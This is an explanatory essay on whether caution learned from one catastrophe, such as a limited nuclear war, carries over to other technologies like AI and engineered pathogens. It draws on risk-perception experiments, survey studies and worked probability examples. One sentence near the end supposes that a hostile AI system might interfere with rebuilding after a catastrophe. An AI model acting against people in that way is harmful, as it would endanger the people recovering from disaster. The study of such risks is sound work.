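# Whether caution learned from one catastrophe transfers to other technologies

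## What would it mean for caution to carry over from one technology to another?

After a disaster, people and governments usually become more careful about the technology that caused it. They may or may not become more careful about other dangerous technologies. The question is sharpest for a limited nuclear war, one that kills very many people but leaves states and industry able to go on developing technology. Such a war would frighten the survivors, but their fear might apply only to nuclear weapons, or it might extend to artificial intelligence (AI) and to engineered pathogens, which are viruses and bacteria altered in a laboratory to spread more easily or kill more often.

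If fear from the war made survivors more careful with other technologies too, the war could lower the chance of a later and even worse catastrophe. The survivors would build AI and edit viruses with no more care than before if the fear made them more careful only with nuclear weapons, and they might be doing so in a poorer and more hostile world.

### Origin in the debate on existential risk

The question comes from the study of existential risk. On the usual definition, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an existential risk threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, names nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI as technologies from which such risks arguably arise. *Extinction of the human species* (2025),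 a review article, separates existential risks from global catastrophic risks, which could seriously damage human well-being across the world but would only sometimes end in extinction. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, places limited nuclear wars at the opposite end of the scale from existential catastrophes and asks whether they even count as global ones.

A limited war therefore matters to existential risk mainly through its effect on later dangers. Several writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, think the direct danger is small. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the chance of extinction below 1% even if the major powers fired their complete arsenals, arguing that blast and fallout would miss much of the inhabited world and that only a change in the climate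 could plausibly kill everyone. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile* gives a 20–50% chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years and an existential risk from nuclear war of around 0.01%. Together, these two figures imply that a nuclear war would have between a 1 in 5,000 and a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If the same war raised or lowered the risk from AI or engineered pathogens by one percentage point, that change would be 20 to 50 times as large as the war's direct risk.

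The calculation is only an illustration. The 0.01% is a judgement and may already include some indirect effects. The profile also reports estimates as high as 1%, and at that level the direct risk would outweigh the shift. Still, smaller wars seem more likely. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* cites February 2024 forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. Assuming that a nuclear detonation kills someone before 2050, the forecasters put the chance of more than 100 detonations in war by that year at 39%, and the chance of more than 1,000 at 11%.

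Nick Beckstead discussed transfer in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (GiveWell, 2015), an essay on the Open Philanthropy Project's grant-making priorities. He argued that events that kill hundreds of millions of people deserve about as much attention as events that kill everyone, with a possible exception for AI. One objection he had heard in conversation was that a catastrophe which civilisation survived might act as a "warning shot", after which society would prepare properly for threats of extinction. Beckstead replied that people react to warning shots too specifically. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50–100 million people, and advocates of better defences against disease still cite it, but it seems to have done much less to make people cautious about nuclear weapons.

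That example is a hard test of the objection. Influenza is a natural disease, and nobody had a nuclear weapon until 27 years later, so the pandemic could hardly have made people careful about nuclear weapons even if caution often spreads. Soeren Mindermann, a reader of the essay, criticized the example for a different reason: the pandemic was not a failure of global coordination, whereas most other global catastrophes probably would be. He wrote that a disaster caused by states failing to cooperate might "inoculate" them against similar failures elsewhere. Beckstead doubted this. He answered that failures of coordination have played a large part in many devastating wars, and those wars do not seem to have prepared anyone to cooperate on climate change. The two men agreed that a lesson might carry over to similar cases, but they disagreed about whether the similarity lies in the hazard itself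 or in how people failed to control it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise* (2013) frames the disagreement in general terms, as one between "inoculation", where a harm now improves matters later, and the "slippery slope", where a harm now leads to more of the same. The founding of the United Nations after the Second World War is an example of inoculation, and the path from the First World War to the Second is one of the slippery slope. The essay argues that slippery-slope arguments are stronger in general, and its main concern is that war would hurry states into a race to build AI. A catastrophe can therefore make some people more careful and still leave the world in greater danger, so evidence that caution spreads would not by itself show whether a war lowers later risk.

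### Three forms of caution

Caution here means a greater willingness to make sacrifices to avoid a harm. It appears in people's judgements when they rate a hazard as worse than they did before, or would give up more to be rid of it. It also appears in professional norms, when engineers, scientists or soldiers come to expect extra care of one another whether or not the law requires it, and in rules and institutions, such as a statute, a treaty or an inspectorate with the power to close a plant.

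One form can change while the others stay the same. Imagine that a warehouse full of lithium batteries, which stores electricity for a town, catches fire and the toxic smoke kills 300 people. A month later, only judgements have changed. Most residents would pay higher bills to have such warehouses moved out of town, but engineers still design them the old way and the fire code is the same. Ten years later, the residents may have stopped worrying, while a law that parliament passed in the year after the fire still keeps battery warehouses 500 metres from the nearest house.

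For this reason, evidence about one form of carryover is poor evidence about another. Surveys record people's judgements, sometimes within minutes of a frightening story, while laws follow months or years of bargaining in which the owners of the warehouses also have a say. Fear could spread widely among the public and barely affect legislation. Laws could also change without widespread public fear, if a small group of officials draws a broad lesson that the public never hears about.

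### Transfer, and how far it might reach

Caution transfers from technology A to technology B when a catastrophe caused by A makes people more cautious about B. Without the catastrophe, their caution about B would be weaker or absent.

Some reductions in risk fall outside this definition. Beckstead mentions the argument that a catastrophe might set industry back further than science and social progress, so that civilisation would be more mature by the time it built advanced AI. The danger from AI might then fall because of the delay, even if nobody had become more careful. Considering a limited nuclear war, which by definition leaves industry able to carry on, helps to separate the effects of caution from those of delay.

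After a catastrophe, caution could follow one of four patterns. It may not change at all, even toward the hazard that did the harm, if people put the event down to bad luck. A local effect raises caution only about that hazard. A gradient effect also raises caution about other hazards, in proportion to their similarity to the first, and a global effect raises it about all hazards, regardless of similarity. Only the gradient and global effects involve transfer. Psychologists distinguished local, gradient and global effects for an experiment on how reports of deaths change readers' other fears.

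The battery fire shows what each pattern predicts. Four other technologies lie at growing distances from the warehouse:

- the same device in another use: the same lithium batteries, driving a passenger ferry;
- a close technical relative: a warehouse of sodium batteries, which have a similar design and a different chemistry;
- a different technology with a similar kind of harm: tanks of chlorine at a waterworks, which could leak a poisonous cloud over the houses nearby;
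- an unrelated technology: a gene-edited variety of wheat.

Suppose a polling firm asks residents before and after the fire whether they want stricter safety measures for each technology, even at a noticeable cost to themselves. The table gives invented figures for the percentage-point rise in the share who say yes.

| Technology | No effect | Local | Gradient | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium battery warehouse | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
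| Lithium batteries on a ferry | 0 | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| Sodium battery warehouse | 0 | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| Chlorine tanks at a waterworks | 0 | 0 | 8 | 30 |
| Gene-edited wheat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |

If caution rose for the ferry and nothing else, the result would be hard to tell from a local effect, since many people would regard the two sets of batteries as a single hazard. The chlorine tanks are a better test of whether caution has spread beyond the original technology. To separate a gradient from a global effect, the firm has to ask about something as remote as the wheat; a study that covered only batteries could easily mistake one for the other. Real results may also mix the patterns. For example, caution might rise slightly for everything and more for close relatives. The four patterns also leave out a fall in caution about other hazards, which could happen if the fire took up all the attention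 people have for danger.

The order of the rows is also disputable. An engineer would consider the sodium batteries more similar to the fire than the chlorine is, while a resident who remembers the smoke might consider the chlorine more similar. Mindermann and Beckstead were arguing over the same difficulty, which affects any prediction about nuclear war. AI has almost nothing in common with a warhead in engineering terms, but rather more as something rival governments might race to acquire. Anyone who predicts a gradient effect has to state which kind of similarity counts, preferably before looking at the results.

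### Telling transfer from coincidence

Suppose that two years after the battery fire, parliament orders waterworks to move their chlorine tanks away from houses. The fire may have led to the order, or parliament might have issued it anyway. Outside an experiment, nobody can observe what would have happened without the fire, but four tests help to judge whether it led to the order.

Caution can only have carried over if the order came after the fire, while the fire was still on people's minds. If civil servants had finished the draft a year before the fire, the case for transfer is much weaker, though the fire may still have revived a stalled draft. The other technology must also exist, or at least be in prospect, while the memory is fresh. The comparison between the 1918 pandemic and nuclear weapons fails this second condition.

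If caution carried over, we would expect the people who made the change to cite the earlier disaster. Minutes and letters from before the decision are better evidence than memoirs, since people looking back on their own choices tend to make their reasons sound neater than they were. Even an early citation can mislead, because a campaigner who has wanted the chlorine moved for 20 years will naturally mention the fire once it has happened. A lack of citations is only weak evidence against transfer, because a general unease can influence a vote without any member of parliament tracing it to the disaster.

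No confounding event, meaning a second disaster or trend at about the same time, should explain the caution equally well. If a chlorine leak abroad killed 50 people in the year after the fire, the leak is the more obvious reason for the order. This is often the hardest test to pass because crises tend to cluster, as Colin Rust, another reader who commented on the GiveWell essay, observed. Rust also observed that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 pandemic and the Second World War. Comparing countries can help. If a neighbouring state heard about the leak but not the fire, and passed the same order, the fire was probably not needed.

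Finally, the new caution must involve a sacrifice, which may be money, time, or a state's military advantage. This test follows from the definition of caution as a willingness to make sacrifices. It excludes much of what is called caution in public life, including bans on things that nobody wanted to do.

By these standards, an analogy in a speech is weak evidence that caution has carried over. It takes little effort and commits nobody to act. The speaker may also have feared technology B first and then looked for a famous disaster to compare it with. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement is good evidence that the signatories thought the comparison would persuade people, but weak evidence that the history of nuclear weapons had made them afraid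 of AI, and it obliged none of them to do anything. The comparison may also carry the wrong lesson. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), calls it misleadingly simple because it likens AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack and leaves out what people later learned about nuclear threats. Beckstead's remark that advocates invoke the 1918 pandemic likewise shows only that the pandemic is useful in argument, not that anyone spent more on preparing for the next one.

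A binding rule is much stronger evidence. The people it burdens have reason to resist, so its supporters must have wanted it enough to overcome them. It also constrains people who never shared the fear, and it can remain in force after the fear has gone. Legislatures and treaty conferences usually leave dated drafts and records of debate, so historians can check the timing and the reasons. The rule alone doesn't show where the caution came from, because the order to move the chlorine would be just as burdensome if the leak abroad had prompted it. The best evidence of transfer is therefore a burdensome rule about a technology that had not yet done serious harm, whose drafters gave the earlier disaster as their reason when they had no nearer disaster to cite.

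## Does fear of one hazard make people fear others?

Psychologists can study how fear affects judgement on a small scale by frightening randomly chosen members of a group and comparing their judgements with everyone else's. Historians cannot make this comparison for a real disaster, because they cannot observe what people would have feared without it. The best-known experiments of this kind appear in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983) by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who also distinguished local, gradient and global effects.

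### Newspaper stories about a single death

Johnson and Tversky studied 18 causes of death, including leukaemia, homicide, traffic accidents and nuclear accidents. To test whether fear spreads more to similar risks, they needed a measure of similarity that did not depend on their results. They used people's judgements of how alike the risks were to arrange them as a tree, with each risk at the tip of a branch. The longer the path between two tips, the less alike people judged those risks to be, so two cancers are much closer together than a cancer and a flood.

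Some subjects read a short newspaper-style account of one person's death, and a control group did not. Everyone then estimated the annual deaths from each of 18 causes. One death is almost no evidence of a national total, so readers who raised their estimates were probably responding to the feeling the story left rather than to its information.

The two psychologists expected a story about a fatal fire to raise people's estimate for fire most, their estimates for similar accidents less, and their estimate for stomach cancer hardly at all. People tend to think something is common if examples come to mind easily, and the story should make other fires easier to recall.

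In the first experiment, however, which had 72 subjects, people who had read a story about a death gave estimates of the number of deaths from various risks that averaged 74% above the control group's. The size of the increase was not significantly related to how similar the risk was to the cause of death in the story, which is the pattern of a global effect.

The experiment that found a 74% rise had only 72 subjects, which may be too few to detect a modest difference between near and distant risks, because estimates of annual deaths vary enormously from person to person. Johnson and Tversky therefore designed later experiments to be more likely to detect a local or gradient effect. In one comparison, subjects who had read about a fatal stabbing raised their estimates for homicide no more than their estimates for natural hazards. Estimates also rose for unwelcome events that were not causes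 of death. Reading a happy story lowered estimates across the board, by about as much as a sad story had raised them.

The happy story is the most informative of these results because it suggests that the subjects' mood caused the effect. Psychologists use the term affect generalisation for cases where a bad feeling from one event influences judgements of unrelated risks. If a cheerful story can undo the effect, the readers had not learned a lesson about danger. Caution of this sort might spread to many other hazards but fade within days.

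The experiments have other limitations. The subjects were students who gave their estimates within minutes of reading. They also estimated deaths, which is not the same as showing caution in the sense of being willing to make sacrifices. Someone who overestimates every cause of death by 74% has no new reason to move money from one to another, and may not want to spend more on any of them. No direct replication of the 1983 experiments appears to have been published, which is a serious gap for a finding that psychologists have cited for four decades.

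### From anxiety to sacrifice

Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, reported two British experiments on whether fear of COVID-19 affects people's willingness to make sacrifices to address other threats. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting the data. In May 2021 they randomly assigned 402 adults to read either a bleak article about the pandemic or an article about the history of doors. The first group then wrote a few lines on what worried them most about the pandemic, and the second wrote about what they would look for when buying a new door. Three participants would each win £10, and everyone had to say in advance how much of the prize they would give to a climate change charity.

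The pandemic article made people more anxious. Its readers rated their anxiety at 47 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36 for those who had read about doors. But the two groups' pledges to the charity differed by only 5 pence, with a 95% confidence interval from 56 pence less to 65 pence more. Their stated intentions to act for the environment did not differ. In the other experiment, with 400 new participants, the same article did not change how people behaved towards refugees.

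These results don't contradict Johnson and Tversky, since Ekinci and Van Lange did not ask people to estimate risks. They do suggest that a burst of anxiety doesn't always lead people to give more money to prevent a different harm. The pandemic was more than a year old by then, so one more article may have added little to what people already felt. In exploratory analyses, people who felt closer to the pandemic gave more to the climate charity, as did people who were more anxious after reading. Both links were weak, and neither shows that these feelings caused people to give more, since someone who is easily moved might both feel closer to the pandemic and give more to charity.

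### The finite pool of worry

The opposite prediction is that fear of a new hazard reduces fear of older ones, because people have limited emotional resources. Elke Weber and other psychologists have used this hypothesis, known as the finite pool of worry, to explain why concern about climate change rises and falls. If the hypothesis is right, a catastrophe could make people less careful about every technology except the one that caused it.

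For a long time there was little evidence. According to Ekinci and Van Lange, the only earlier experimental test was a 2004 study in which farmers saw either a forecast of a very dry spring or a summary of past seasons. Farmers who saw the forecast worried more about climate and less about other risks, but only 14 farmers took part. Opinion polls showed a similar pattern. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, as the financial crisis unfolded. Politicians were also changing what they said about the climate in those years, so the crisis may not have caused the drop.

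COVID-19 provided a much larger test, since a new and frightening threat reached almost everyone within weeks. For *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United States, Italy and China how much they attended to and worried about various threats, and also counted mentions on Twitter and in the news. As attention to the pandemic and worry about it grew, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Repeated surveys of the same large group of Americans gave the same result. People who worried more about the pandemic also tended to worry more about the climate, and a belief that the two problems are connected did not fully explain why.

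Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Britain. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* compares the answers that the same 1,858 people gave in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small change of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Belief that climate change is real rose slightly. In June 2020, 55% of the sample called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world, and 33% chose COVID-19.

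The same researchers examined nearly 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020, although British people still considered climate change a grave danger.

Two studies are often cited as evidence for a finite pool of worry. According to Błaszczyk and Dyczek's *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (2025), Smirnov and Hsieh found that social media discussion of climate change declined as COVID-19 cases rose, and Gregersen and colleagues found a small decrease in climate concern in Norway. Sisco and colleagues would predict the decline on social media, because tweets reflect what people are paying attention to. The Norwegian result is a small exception, because it shows a drop in concern rather than attention.

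Attention to a hazard can fall while worry about it does not, because the two are limited in different ways. Attention takes time and space. In 11 countries, at least a quarter of online front-page news stories between January and October 2020 covered COVID-19, taking space that other subjects could have had. Worry about a familiar danger is closer to a standing opinion. Someone who has not thought about the climate for a month can still tell a pollster that it alarms them as much as ever. The pollster's question also draws their attention back to the subject, which is one reason surveys may understate the effect of a distraction.

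A catastrophe could leave public judgement of other hazards unchanged but take up the time needed to act on them. Engineers have to spend hours on a safety standard, and a parliament has to find time for a bill. Some evidence suggests that distraction also affects support for policy. In a study summarised by Błaszczyk and Dyczek, Genschel and colleagues found that Europeans supported climate policies less after reading messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than after reading messages about the climate alone. But in another experiment covered by the same review, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

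Worry about climate change is unusually persistent. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, because opinions settle as a subject becomes familiar. Someone who has heard about warming for 20 years has a settled view to return to after a crisis. If a crisis draws attention away from a technology that few people have thought about, people might never form a view of it at all. The COVID-19 studies can't rule that out.

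One study suggests that growing concern about one problem may raise or reduce concern about another, depending on which concern is growing. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Marasco, Romano and Sotis, 2023) analysed the European Union's Eurobarometer polls in 31 countries from 2012 to 2019, using a biological model of competing species in which one population may shrink as another grows, or both may grow together. Growing concern about the economy usually went with downward pressure on concern about the environment (61% of the time), while growing concern about the environment usually went with rising concern about the economy (62%).

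The result is hard to interpret because Eurobarometer asked people to name at most two important issues they were facing personally. Someone who already had two and then faced a third had to leave one out, even if all three still troubled them. The limit will therefore produce some crowding out regardless of how worried people are, and the answers reflect priorities more than worry.

None of these crises closely resembles a nuclear war. The nearest evidence comes from Ukraine, where Błaszczyk and Dyczek used a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in September and October 2023, about 19 months into the full-scale invasion. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely, and 49% were still rather or very worried about suffering severe weather linked to climate change within three years. The war had not driven out all other worries, but without a matching survey from before the invasion,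 it is unclear whether climate worry had fallen. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 article on young people's mental health, cites research that found climate worry fell during armed conflict, and calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

### Public opinion after Fukushima

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was a technological disaster, unlike a pandemic or a newspaper story, although a natural disaster set it off. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Two sets of surveys were already under way in other countries, so researchers could compare people who answered before the accident with those who answered after it.

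In the conference poster *Fukushima Effect on Environmental Attitudes*, Vogl used interviews from 32 countries. On an index from 0 to 100, the perceived danger of nuclear power stations averaged 67 before the Fukushima accident and 76 after it. A separate index of general environmental concern, built from nine questions, went from 49 to 48. These results are consistent with an effect limited to nuclear power.

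Different people answered before and after the accident, and countries ran their interviews at different times, so part of the nine-point gap could reflect who was interviewed later. Vogl used a statistical model that accounts for lasting differences between countries, but it cannot remove every difference between the two groups.

The German evidence has a stronger design. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) used a panel survey that interviews the same households every year. The sample was 10,089 people who answered in both 2010 and 2011, about half of whom gave their 2011 interview after the accident. The study compared how much each person's answers had changed since 2010 between those interviewed before 11 March and those interviewed afterwards. This removes the effect of lasting differences between individuals.

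The Fukushima accident raised the share of Germans who were "very concerned" about environmental protection by 6 to 7 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. The share who placed themselves on the two most cautious steps of an 11-step scale of willingness to take risks rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a usual level of about 11%. Worries about job security, health, the economy and crime did not change significantly. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the accident had happened on 11 March 2010 or 2012, they found no effect on environmental concern, as expected if the accident had caused the increase.

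| | Vogl | Goebel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 32 countries | Germany |
| People compared | Different people before and after | Each person with their own answers a year earlier |
| Perceived danger of nuclear power | Up from 67 to 76 out of 100 | – |
| Environmental concern | 49 before, 48 after, out of 100 | "Very concerned" up 6–7 points |
| Worry about jobs, health, economy, crime | – | No significant change |
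| General attitude to risk | – | "Very risk averse" up 1.7 points |

The two studies seem to disagree about environmental concern, probably in large part because they measured it differently. The Germans answered a single broad question about environmental protection, and many of them probably thought of reactors, since their country had argued about nuclear power for decades. Vogl's nine questions are less open to that interpretation. His average also covers 32 countries, most of which had no debate as fierce as Germany's, so concern could easily have risen in Germany while the average stayed the same.

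Other details in the German data also suggest that people were worrying about their own reactors. A poll three days after the accident found that 70% of Germans thought a similar catastrophe could happen in Germany. Concern rose more among people who lived 50 to 80 kilometres from a nuclear plant, although not among those who lived closer. On 30 May the government announced that it would close all the country's reactors, and the share of people who were very concerned about the environment then fell by 8 to 9 points. Goebel and colleagues acknowledge that interest in the accident was fading by then, so the announcement may not explain the whole fall. They compare it with the response to the Chernobyl accident of 1986, after which Germany announced no such closure. Concern rose by 10 to 12 points that time and was still 4 to 10 points higher in each of the next three years. If the announcement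 did reduce concern about the environment, much of that concern was fear of reactors.

The small rise in risk aversion is harder to explain this way. It did not reverse when the government announced the closures, so it may have been something broader than fear of a local meltdown. The journal version, *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics* (2015), still reports the rise. It is the best sign in either study of a global effect outside the laboratory, but only about one German in 60 moved into the most cautious group, and the same survey showed no matching rise in worry about health or crime.

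The results from Japan are different. Goebel and colleagues cite a survey by Hanaoka and co-workers in which people in the regions hit hardest by the disaster became more willing to take risks. According to Błaszczyk and Dyczek, Nakayachi and colleagues found that Japanese people became more concerned about some threats and less concerned about others after the earthquake and nuclear accident. Distance might explain part of the contrast. For Germans, Fukushima was a warning about something that could still happen, whereas people in northern Japan had lost homes and relatives, and some ordinary risks may have seemed trivial by comparison.

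Neither Vogl nor the German team tested whether fear of nuclear power spreads mainly to similar hazards or does not spread at all. Worries about jobs, health, the economy and crime did not change, which is evidence against a large general effect. But these worries are all remote from a reactor, so fear could still have spread to other industrial hazards, such as chemical plants or dams, without appearing in either set of figures.

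### Fear and anger

On Johnson and Tversky's account, anything that lowered a reader's mood should raise every estimate of risk. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner disputed this in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), arguing that two unpleasant emotions, fear and anger, have different effects. Frightened people, they argued, feel uncertain and at the mercy of events, while angry people feel sure of what happened and believe that people can control what comes next. They therefore expected fear to make the future look more dangerous and anger to make it look safer. In their experiments, fearful people did make pessimistic judgements and prefer safe options, while angry people were nearly as optimistic as happy ones and more inclined to gamble.

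The effect of a catastrophe on other fears may depend on whom people blame. Survivors of a bombing have an enemy to be angry at, while survivors of an earthquake have few people to blame. Researchers measured both fear and anger in Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An angry public might demand revenge and become less worried about technologies that promise it.

A replication has supported only part of the account. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three of the four original experiments with 780 Americans. The study was a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the methods before anyone had seen the results. They confirmed the predicted links between emotion and optimism about risk in general, about good events and about ambiguous events. They found no support for the predictions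 about bad events or about people's choices between safe and risky options. They also added a test of hope, and the results did not match what the theory implies.

Those failures affect the parts of the theory that matter most here, because a future disaster is a bad event and caution about technology is a choice between safer and riskier options. The three repeated experiments also compared people who are fearful or angry by temperament, so they cannot show what happens when an event makes a calm person afraid. Lerner and Keltner induced the two emotions in their fourth experiment, but Lu and colleagues did not repeat it. The idea that anger cancels the spread of fear is plausible but not yet well supported.

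### Investors who lost money

Most of this evidence covers minutes or months, but *Depression Babies* (2011) covers whole lifetimes. In it, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel tested whether living through bad years on the financial markets makes people avoid risk long afterwards. They used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 and calculated the returns that stocks and bonds had earned during each respondent's life. Because people of different ages had lived through different markets, Malmendier and Nagel could compare respondents in the same year and still control for age.

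People who had lived through poor stock returns were less likely to own stocks, invested a smaller share of their savings in them if they did, and expected lower future returns. People who had lived through poor bond returns were less likely to own bonds. Recent years had more influence than distant ones, especially among the young, but older experience still had some effect. When investing, people were therefore cautious mainly about the type of asset whose poor returns they had lived through.

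People who had experienced poor stock returns also said they were less willing to take financial risks in general. The question was only about money, so the answers don't show whether someone who distrusted the stock market after 1929 was also more careful with electricity or cars. The answers are also weaker evidence than the findings about bonds and stocks, which come from investment choices that cost people returns.

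## How far should a reasonable observer generalise from one catastrophe?

Someone who loses money on bonds and never buys them again may have learned something true about bonds, or may be overreacting. The same is true of people who become more cautious after living through a catastrophe. Surveys can measure how far their caution spreads to other technologies, but not whether it spreads too far or not far enough. To judge that, we need to know how much the catastrophe would change the beliefs of someone who reasoned carefully from the evidence.

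### Shared causes

A disaster with one technology is evidence about another only if a shared cause makes disasters more likely in both. Suppose a lithium battery fire kills people in a town whose waterworks stores chlorine in tanks. If investigators trace the fire to a badly made part inside the cells, the residents have learned nothing about the waterworks, because chlorine tanks contain no such part. But if investigators find that the town's safety inspector took bribes to skip his visits, and he also inspects the waterworks, the residents have good reason to worry about chlorine, even though the fire was no deadlier.

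An example with invented numbers shows how this works for nuclear war and AI. Let G be the claim that institutions handle dangerous technologies badly, and suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that G is true. If it is true, nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening in some period, and so does an AI catastrophe. If it is false, each has a 5% chance. Suppose also that the two are independent once we know whether G is true, so the only thing a war can reveal about AI is how likely G is. Before any war, the observer's estimate of the AI risk is:

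0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095, or 9.5%

Now a nuclear war happens. To see how much more likely this makes G, imagine 1,000 possible worlds that match the observer's beliefs. G is true in 300 of them, and 60 of those have a nuclear war. It is false in the other 700, and 35 of those have one. War therefore happens in 95 worlds, and G is true in 60 of the 95, or about 63%. The new estimate of the AI risk is:

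0.632 × 0.2 + 0.368 × 0.05 ≈ 0.145, or 14.5%

Suppose instead that nuclear war is mostly bad luck and depends only weakly on institutions. Its chance is 12% if G is true and 10% if G is false, and the figures for AI stay the same. War now happens in 36 of the 300 worlds where G is true and in 70 of the 700 where it is false. G is therefore true in 36 of the 106 worlds with a war, or 34%, up from 30% before the war. Because the observer's opinion of institutions has barely changed, their estimate of the AI risk rises only to about 10.1%.

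| | Before the war | After a war that depends strongly on G | After a war that depends weakly on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that institutions are bad (G) | 30% | 63% | 34% |
| Risk of an AI catastrophe | 9.5% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

If the sacrifice worth making to avoid a harm is proportional to its probability, the observer should be willing to give up about 50% more for AI safety when the link is strong, but only about 6% more when it is weak. How much caution should transfer therefore depends on what caused the catastrophe. An observer who blames bad institutions has evidence that AI is also riskier than they thought and should become more careful about it, but a freak accident provides hardly any evidence that every new technology should be feared. Survivors of a nuclear war would probably disagree about its cause, and so about how careful to be with everything else.

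The size of the change also depends on what people believed beforehand. A pessimist who was already 90% sure of G would put the AI risk at 18.5% before the war and, even with the strong link, at only 19.6% after it. That small change would look like indifference in a survey, although the pessimist has made no mistake. A period without a nuclear war should also change the estimate. With the strong link and the original 30% confidence in G, it should lower the estimate of AI risk slightly, from 9.5% to 9.0%.

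Which pattern in the battery example is reasonable depends on the cause of the catastrophe. A local effect is reasonable if the cause is peculiar to one technology, and a nearly global effect is reasonable if the cause is at work everywhere. A gradient effect is reasonable only if similar technologies also share causes, which they often but not always do. If the cause was the bribed inspector, an observer has reason to be more cautious about chlorine checked by the same inspector, but not about identical batteries in a town with an honest one.

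The independence assumption leaves out any effect the war has on AI. A war might start an arms race, or it might lead to reforms that make G less true. The 14.5% is therefore a reasonable observer's estimate on the day after the war, before anyone has reacted to it.

### How bad catastrophes get

Caution depends on how likely people think harm is and how severe they expect it to be, and surviving a limited war could lower the severity they expect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thinks civilisation is equally likely to be fragile or resilient. A major catastrophe would have a 50% chance of ending a fragile civilisation and a 10% chance of ending a resilient one, so the observer puts the overall chance at 30%.

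If civilisation survives a nuclear war, the probability of the fragile view falls from 50% to about 36%, because survival had a 50% chance under that view and a 90% chance under the resilient view. The chance that the next catastrophe would end civilisation falls from 30% to about 24%.

Multiplying the two estimates gives the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends civilisation. Before the war, this was 9.5% × 30%, or about 2.9%. After the war, it rises to about 3.5% if the war depended strongly on G, but falls to about 2.5% if the dependence was weak. In the weak case, an observer could reasonably worry slightly less about AI after a nuclear war that killed millions of people.

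The argument has weaknesses. Only people whose civilisation survived can make it, and how much they may conclude from their survival is a hard question in probability theory. The war may also have used up the food stocks, spare capacity and goodwill that made survival possible, leaving less to withstand the next shock. The need for a shared cause applies here too. People can rebuild after a war because the bombs stop falling, but an engineered virus keeps spreading, and a hostile AI system might interfere with the rebuilding.

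### Shepard's law

Few people do sums like these after a disaster. They are more likely to react to whatever reminds them of it. A child whom a wasp has stung will probably avoid hornets, be wary of bees and ignore butterflies. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed a mathematical rule for this kind of behaviour. He found that the probability of extending a learned response from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them:

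g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance, k sets how quickly the response fades as distance grows, and g is the share of the original response that remains. The distance is how different the two things seem to the person or animal. Researchers infer it from their responses, and it need not match any physical difference.

If a nuclear war raised the share of people who want stricter control of nuclear weapons by 30 percentage points, and k were 0.7, the response would roughly halve with each unit of distance. Support for controlling another technology would rise by 15 points at one unit, 7 points at two, and only 1 point at five. AI might be one unit away for a diplomat who sees it as part of an arms race and five for a programmer who sees it as software, so the law is of little use for forecasting until someone has measured the distance.

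Until recently, most evidence for the law came from small experiments. Marjieh (2024) tested it with 390,819 judgements about natural images from 2,406 Americans and found that it held. An earlier version of the paper, *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023), reports the same result. However, recognising a picture is very different from fearing a technology, and in Johnson and Tversky's experiments fear did not decline as similarity decreased. The law describes what people infer from an event, and may not apply to the effects of a bad mood.

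The exponential shape is more sensible than it may look. According to *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990), it follows if a learner knows that one thing is harmful and assumes that it belongs to a larger region of harmful things, whose location, size and shape are unknown. Suppose hazards lie along a line, and the dangerous stretch around the one that did the harm is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4 units long, and equally likely to lie in any position that includes that hazard. A hazard one unit away would then have a 42% chance of being inside the stretch, a hazard two units away 17%, and a hazard three units away 8%. The probability drops fast at first and then more slowly, much like an exponential curve.

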